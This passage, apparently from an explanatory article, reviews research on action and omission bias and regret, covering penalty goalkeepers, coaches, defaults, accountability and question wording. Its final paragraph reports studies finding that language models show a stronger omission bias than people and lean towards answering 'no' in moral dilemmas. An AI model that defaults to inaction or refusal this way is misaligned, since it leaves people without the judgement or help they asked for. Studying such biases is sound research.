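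Diving could also be a sensible strategy, because kickers can respond to what goalkeepers do. Suppose, for illustration, that a goalkeeper who stays in the centre saves 60% of shots aimed there and no others, while one who dives saves 30% of shots to the side he chooses. If a quarter of shots go to the centre and the rest are split evenly between the sides, staying saves 15% of penalties and diving saves about 11%. But if kickers expected goalkeepers to stay, they would aim for the sides more often. Once fewer than a fifth of shots went to the centre, diving would save more.

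Goalkeepers could therefore be playing well even if they rarely stay in the centre. A persistently higher save rate for staying than for diving would be better evidence of bias, since a goalkeeper could then save more penalties by staying slightly more often, at least until kickers noticed. But it would not show that regret was the reason for the bias.

Basketball coaches also make changes after a defeat, even when the result reveals little about how well the team played. *Replication* (2023) confirmed an earlier finding by Lefgren and colleagues that coaches in the NBA, the American professional league, change their starting line-ups more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins. Teams that narrowly lose have usually played about as well as teams that narrowly win, so the result alone is a poor reason to treat them differently. The pattern also appeared in women's professional basketball,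 college basketball and professional American football, although it has sometimes weakened over time.

The pattern resembles the rule Zeelenberg and colleagues had in mind, which is to stay with a choice after success and change it after failure. But it is not clear evidence of action bias, because coaches may change too much after narrow losses or too little after narrow wins, and the difference between the two cannot show which. It also does not show whether they were trying to avoid regret, answer critics or learn from a result they took too seriously.

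### Regret in the long run

The inaction effect is easy to confuse with a separate claim about how regret changes over time. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that people regret their actions more at first but their failures to act more in the long run, because the pain of a bad action fades sooner. Kahneman objected that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very distressing. The three then studied the question together in *Varieties of regret* (1998) and found that regrets about actions mainly involved "hot" emotions such as anger.

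The losing coach who kept his team is a different case. He feels regret immediately after the match, and Zeelenberg and colleagues argue that this regret is hot rather than wistful. It stems from the earlier defeat, not the passage of time.

The claim about time has mixed support. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 replication by Yeung and Feldman that supported three of the original studies, with weaker effects, but not a fourth. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, reports that 988 Americans took part. In the fourth study, people compared their recent regrets with those from their whole lives, and the balance between actions and inactions barely changed in the replication. The original study had only 32 participants, but it is the most direct test of whether people's own regrets shift from actions to inactions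 over time.

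## What tips people towards acting or not acting

The causation and normality explanations usually predict the same behaviour, so the useful evidence comes from situations where their predictions differ. If people mainly object to causing harm, they should be reluctant to act when acting might hurt someone, even where acting is usual, but not when nobody can be hurt. If they mainly avoid what is abnormal, they should be reluctant to choose whichever option is unusual, even when that option is doing nothing.

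### Whether harm is in view

Studies of omission bias nearly always describe a bad outcome or the risk of one. Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021), in *Are Actions Better than Inactions?*, looked at cases without one. In the first of their four experiments, 465 Americans imagined either flipping a switch or not flipping it. Some read nothing more, while others read that they had saved or wasted energy by leaving the lights off or on in an empty room. Participants then rated the behaviour from 1 (completely negative or undesirable) to 7 (completely positive or desirable).

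| Outcome | Flipping the switch | Not flipping the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 5.40 | 4.34 |
| Energy saved | 6.40 | 5.82 |
| Energy wasted | 3.13 | 3.19 |

People preferred the action by about a point when they knew nothing about its outcome, but the preference disappeared when the outcome was bad. A larger experiment with 990 Americans found the same pattern. Sunderrajan and Albarracín conclude that people assume actions turn out well and inactions turn out badly unless they learn otherwise.

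People also assume that actions have a purpose. When 369 students imagined pressing or not pressing a button, they rated pressing it higher (4.71 against 3.82), but the difference disappeared when they were told that they had no goal. The larger experiment varied both outcome and purpose, and outcome had the stronger effect.

In the last experiment, 141 people chose between answering prompts by selecting a button and only checking whether a button was already selected. Just over 75% chose the active task, but they did not enjoy it significantly more than the others enjoyed the checking task. Some may have expected checking to be boring, so the choice is weaker evidence than the ratings that people like taking action.

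These results partly support the causation view, under which people have no reason to avoid acting when there is no harm to cause. But the view does not explain why they would prefer action to inaction. It also predicts that people will rate action lower than inaction when energy is wasted, whereas they rated the two about equally. Wasted electricity may be too small a harm to test that prediction properly, since it has no identifiable victim.

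As an explanation, Feldman and colleagues suggest that people generally regard action as the norm, and that possible harm reverses this. In the switch experiments, the preference for action disappeared but did not reverse. The experiments also did not measure which behaviour participants considered normal. The change in preference is therefore the only evidence that the norm changed, which makes the explanation circular.

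Better evidence comes from experiments in which Baron and Ritov varied whether an act or an omission led to the better of two known outcomes. People always judged acts that led to the worse outcome more harshly than omissions that did so. For the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. We would expect this if people give someone who directly causes an outcome more blame when it is bad and more credit when it is good. Norm theory also predicts stronger reactions to good outcomes, but normality had little effect on expected joy when Feldman tested it with the football coaches.

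### Defaults and the status quo

In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated reluctance to act from attachment to the status quo by using scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. An everyday example would be an energy contract that moves customers to a new tariff unless they object. Attachment to the old tariff should lead customers to object, while reluctance to act should lead them to let the change happen.

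Ritov and Baron found that people preferred inaction even when it brought change. People also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by action than by inaction, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. Ritov and Baron then used a matching task, in which people state what would make two options equally attractive instead of choosing between them. This task did not require action, and participants showed no status quo bias. Ritov and Baron concluded that a bias toward omissions causes at least part of the apparent attachment to the status quo.

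This favours the causation view over the idea that people simply like things as they are. It counts less against the normality view, because the present state is only one standard of what is normal. Another is what most people do, which may be to let a scheduled change go ahead.

Defaults have a large effect on real decisions, but the reasons are less clear. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023), in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, report that about 90% of people are listed as organ donors in European countries that enrol everyone who does not object, compared with about 15% in those where people must sign up. Some people may be reluctant to override the default, and others may take it as a sign of what is expected of them. Many may never have thought about the question, in which case the difference would not be evidence of action bias or omission bias.

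#### Changing course and starting something

Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, compared starting something new with replacing an earlier decision, using stories about investments, university courses, jobs and parties during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one version of the job story, both characters already had a job and one switched to another company. In the other, neither had a job and one accepted an offer. After excluding people who misunderstood the stories, the researchers had answers from 162 Iranians.

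Participants rated which character would feel more regret on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant equal regret. When action meant changing course, the average rating was 0.58 standard deviations from the midpoint, towards more regret for acting. When it meant starting something, the difference from the midpoint was 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Other participants read about good outcomes, and they expected more joy from the character who acted in both versions (0.72 and 0.49).

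The causation view does not predict this difference in regret, since a first-time buyer of shares causes the loss as directly as someone who switches. Sepehrinia and colleagues explain the difference by normality. They argue that people expect others to stick to their earlier decisions, partly because of the time and effort already invested and partly because changing one's mind can damage one's reputation. But they did not measure these expectations. Another possible explanation is that a person who switches gives up something they already had, which may make a bad result more painful.

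The difference appeared in the stories about jobs and courses but not in those about parties or investments, although the investment story was closest to Kahneman and Tversky's original. In the job story, people seem to have expected more regret from the unemployed character who turned down an offer than from the one who accepted it. Sepehrinia and colleagues describe this result as more regret for action, but their test statistic has the opposite sign. If the sign is right, the result supports the normality view, because someone without work would normally take a job.

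#### Regret across studies

Han and colleagues combined 59 results from 13 papers to see whether people regret a bad decision less if they avoided making an active choice. Keeping the status quo reduced regret by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.74). Choosing an option that required no action did not reliably reduce regret; the estimated effect was a slight increase of 0.11 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.43).

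This may not contradict Ritov and Baron's finding that action mattered whether or not it preserved the status quo. People usually keep the status quo by doing nothing, so studies of the status quo may include some of the effect of inaction. There is also little evidence on inaction itself. Han and colleagues give the number of results as 13 in one place and 20 in another, and say seven of the 13 came from a single paper. Their analysis gives good reason to think people regret keeping the status quo less than changing it, but it cannot show that inaction makes no difference.

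Keeping the status quo increased regret by 1.40 standard deviations when the same choice had already turned out badly, and reduced it by 1.04 when the choice had turned out well. This agrees with the experiments on losing football coaches. However, each figure is based on only four results, and some of them come from Zeelenberg's own research, so they do not independently confirm the inaction effect.

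### Accountability and responsibility

People who expect to have to justify a decision must consider what others will condemn. In *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994), Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to act as regulators and decide whether to allow a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Those who expected to have to justify their decision were more reluctant to allow the drug if it was not already on the market. They were also more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else.

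Both explanations fit this result, because approval would make the regulator a cause of the drug's harms and would also change existing policy. The result still shows that people may hold back to avoid criticism, even if they do not think approval would be worse for patients overall.

Peter DeScioli and colleagues tested this motive more directly in *The omission strategy* (2011). Players could take money from another person either actively or by letting a timer run out. They let it run out more often when a third person could punish them. If they had done so only because they disliked acting, the threat of punishment should have made no difference. At least in this game, some people chose an omission because they expected less punishment for it.

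*The omission effect in moral cognition*, another 2011 paper by DeScioli and colleagues, proposed that observers are more lenient towards omissions because omissions usually leave little evidence that anyone made a choice. In the experiments, some characters could have saved a person's life but instead pressed a button that had no effect on the victim. Participants judged these characters as harshly as those who caused the death directly.

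This is a problem for the causation view, because pressing the useless button did not contribute to the death. One possible explanation is that pressing it removed any doubt about whether the character had noticed the danger and decided not to help. But evidence of a choice cannot explain all of omission bias either, because Spranca and colleagues told their participants what the tennis player intended, and many still judged his silence less harshly than his recommendation.

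In some roles, such as goalkeeper or coach of a losing team, doing nothing may attract more blame than acting. Sepehrinia and colleagues cite a review of research on health decisions, including vaccination, which found that people expected to regret failing to act more than acting. According to the review, this is because medical authorities are more likely to condemn people who do not get vaccinated, and people also blame themselves more.

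Ritov and Baron's vaccination problem would lead us to expect the opposite, but the two are not directly comparable. In their problem, an experimenter set the risks and could make the vaccine almost as dangerous as the disease. In real health decisions, the benefits of the recommended action usually far outweigh its risks, so it may be reasonable to regret inaction more. Accountability gives people a reason to avoid whatever their audience is likely to blame them for, whether that is acting or failing to act.

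Han and colleagues argue that being able to blame someone or something else is not enough to reduce regret, because several ways of avoiding a decision let people shift blame, but only keeping the status quo reliably reduced regret. However, they had only two results on delegating a choice to another person, and both pointed to less regret. This evidence is too limited to rule out responsibility as a cause of regret.

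Group decisions divide responsibility among many people. *Do we regret group actions more than group inactions?* (2025) describes three experiments about the US Congress's 2024 stalemate over aid to Ukraine. Participants read that the stalemate had bad consequences and that Congress had reached it either actively or passively. The individual experiments gave mixed results, but an exploratory analysis of all three together found a small action effect. People may therefore regret a group's actions slightly more than its inactions, though this still needs a test planned in advance.

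### The form of the question

Many findings about regret depend on asking people which of two characters feels worse. Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi questioned this method in seven studies, whose plans they registered before collecting data. They used scenarios from earlier research, with both good and bad outcomes. According to Esade, people tended to choose the character who had acted when they had to pick one of the two, but most usually answered that both felt the same when they had that option.

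Most people also gave the two characters similar ratings when rating them separately. In six of the seven studies, a minority consistently expected stronger feelings after action. Evangelidis and Gunadi argue that people may not hold a strong belief about action and emotion beforehand, but form one in response to the question.

To see how a forced choice could produce the 92% in the investor scenario, suppose 70 out of 100 people think the two men feel the same, 25 think George feels worse and 5 think Paul does. If the 70 choose at random, about 60 people in total will name George. If they all lean slightly towards George, or guess that he is the expected answer, 95 will. Because the same beliefs can produce either a modest majority or near agreement, a high percentage does not show that most people see a meaningful difference.

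The action effect still exists. In the example, people who see a difference name George five times as often as Paul. Some rating studies that let people say there was no difference, including the one by Sepehrinia and colleagues, also found an effect. Han and colleagues included only studies that measured regret on a scale, so forced choices cannot explain their result for the status quo. But a minority who see a large difference can move an average away from zero, and these analyses don't show how many people see a difference.

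The criticism also applies to the inaction effect, but Zeelenberg and colleagues' second experiment used separate ratings and found the same reversal after a defeat. An earlier loss therefore probably changes how much regret people expect, though the team's forced-choice experiments may overstate how many people believe in the difference.

Studies of choice are less vulnerable, because real decisions often force people to pick an option. A parent who sees no difference between vaccinating and not vaccinating must still do one or the other, and a slight preference can decide which. Evangelidis and Gunadi also asked about other people's feelings, not about what participants would feel or do themselves. Their findings do weaken the explanation that omission bias occurs because people expect to regret action more than inaction. If most people expect no difference in regret, then blame, causation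 or a simple reluctance to act may explain more of their choices.

The wording of a question also affects language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias than people, and that most also leaned towards answering "no". The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 218 dilemmas, each worded in two ways so that inaction led to opposite outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction both times in 18% of the dilemmas, Grok 4.3 in 12% and GLM-4.6 in 25%. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results do not show whether these models are still more biased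 than humans.
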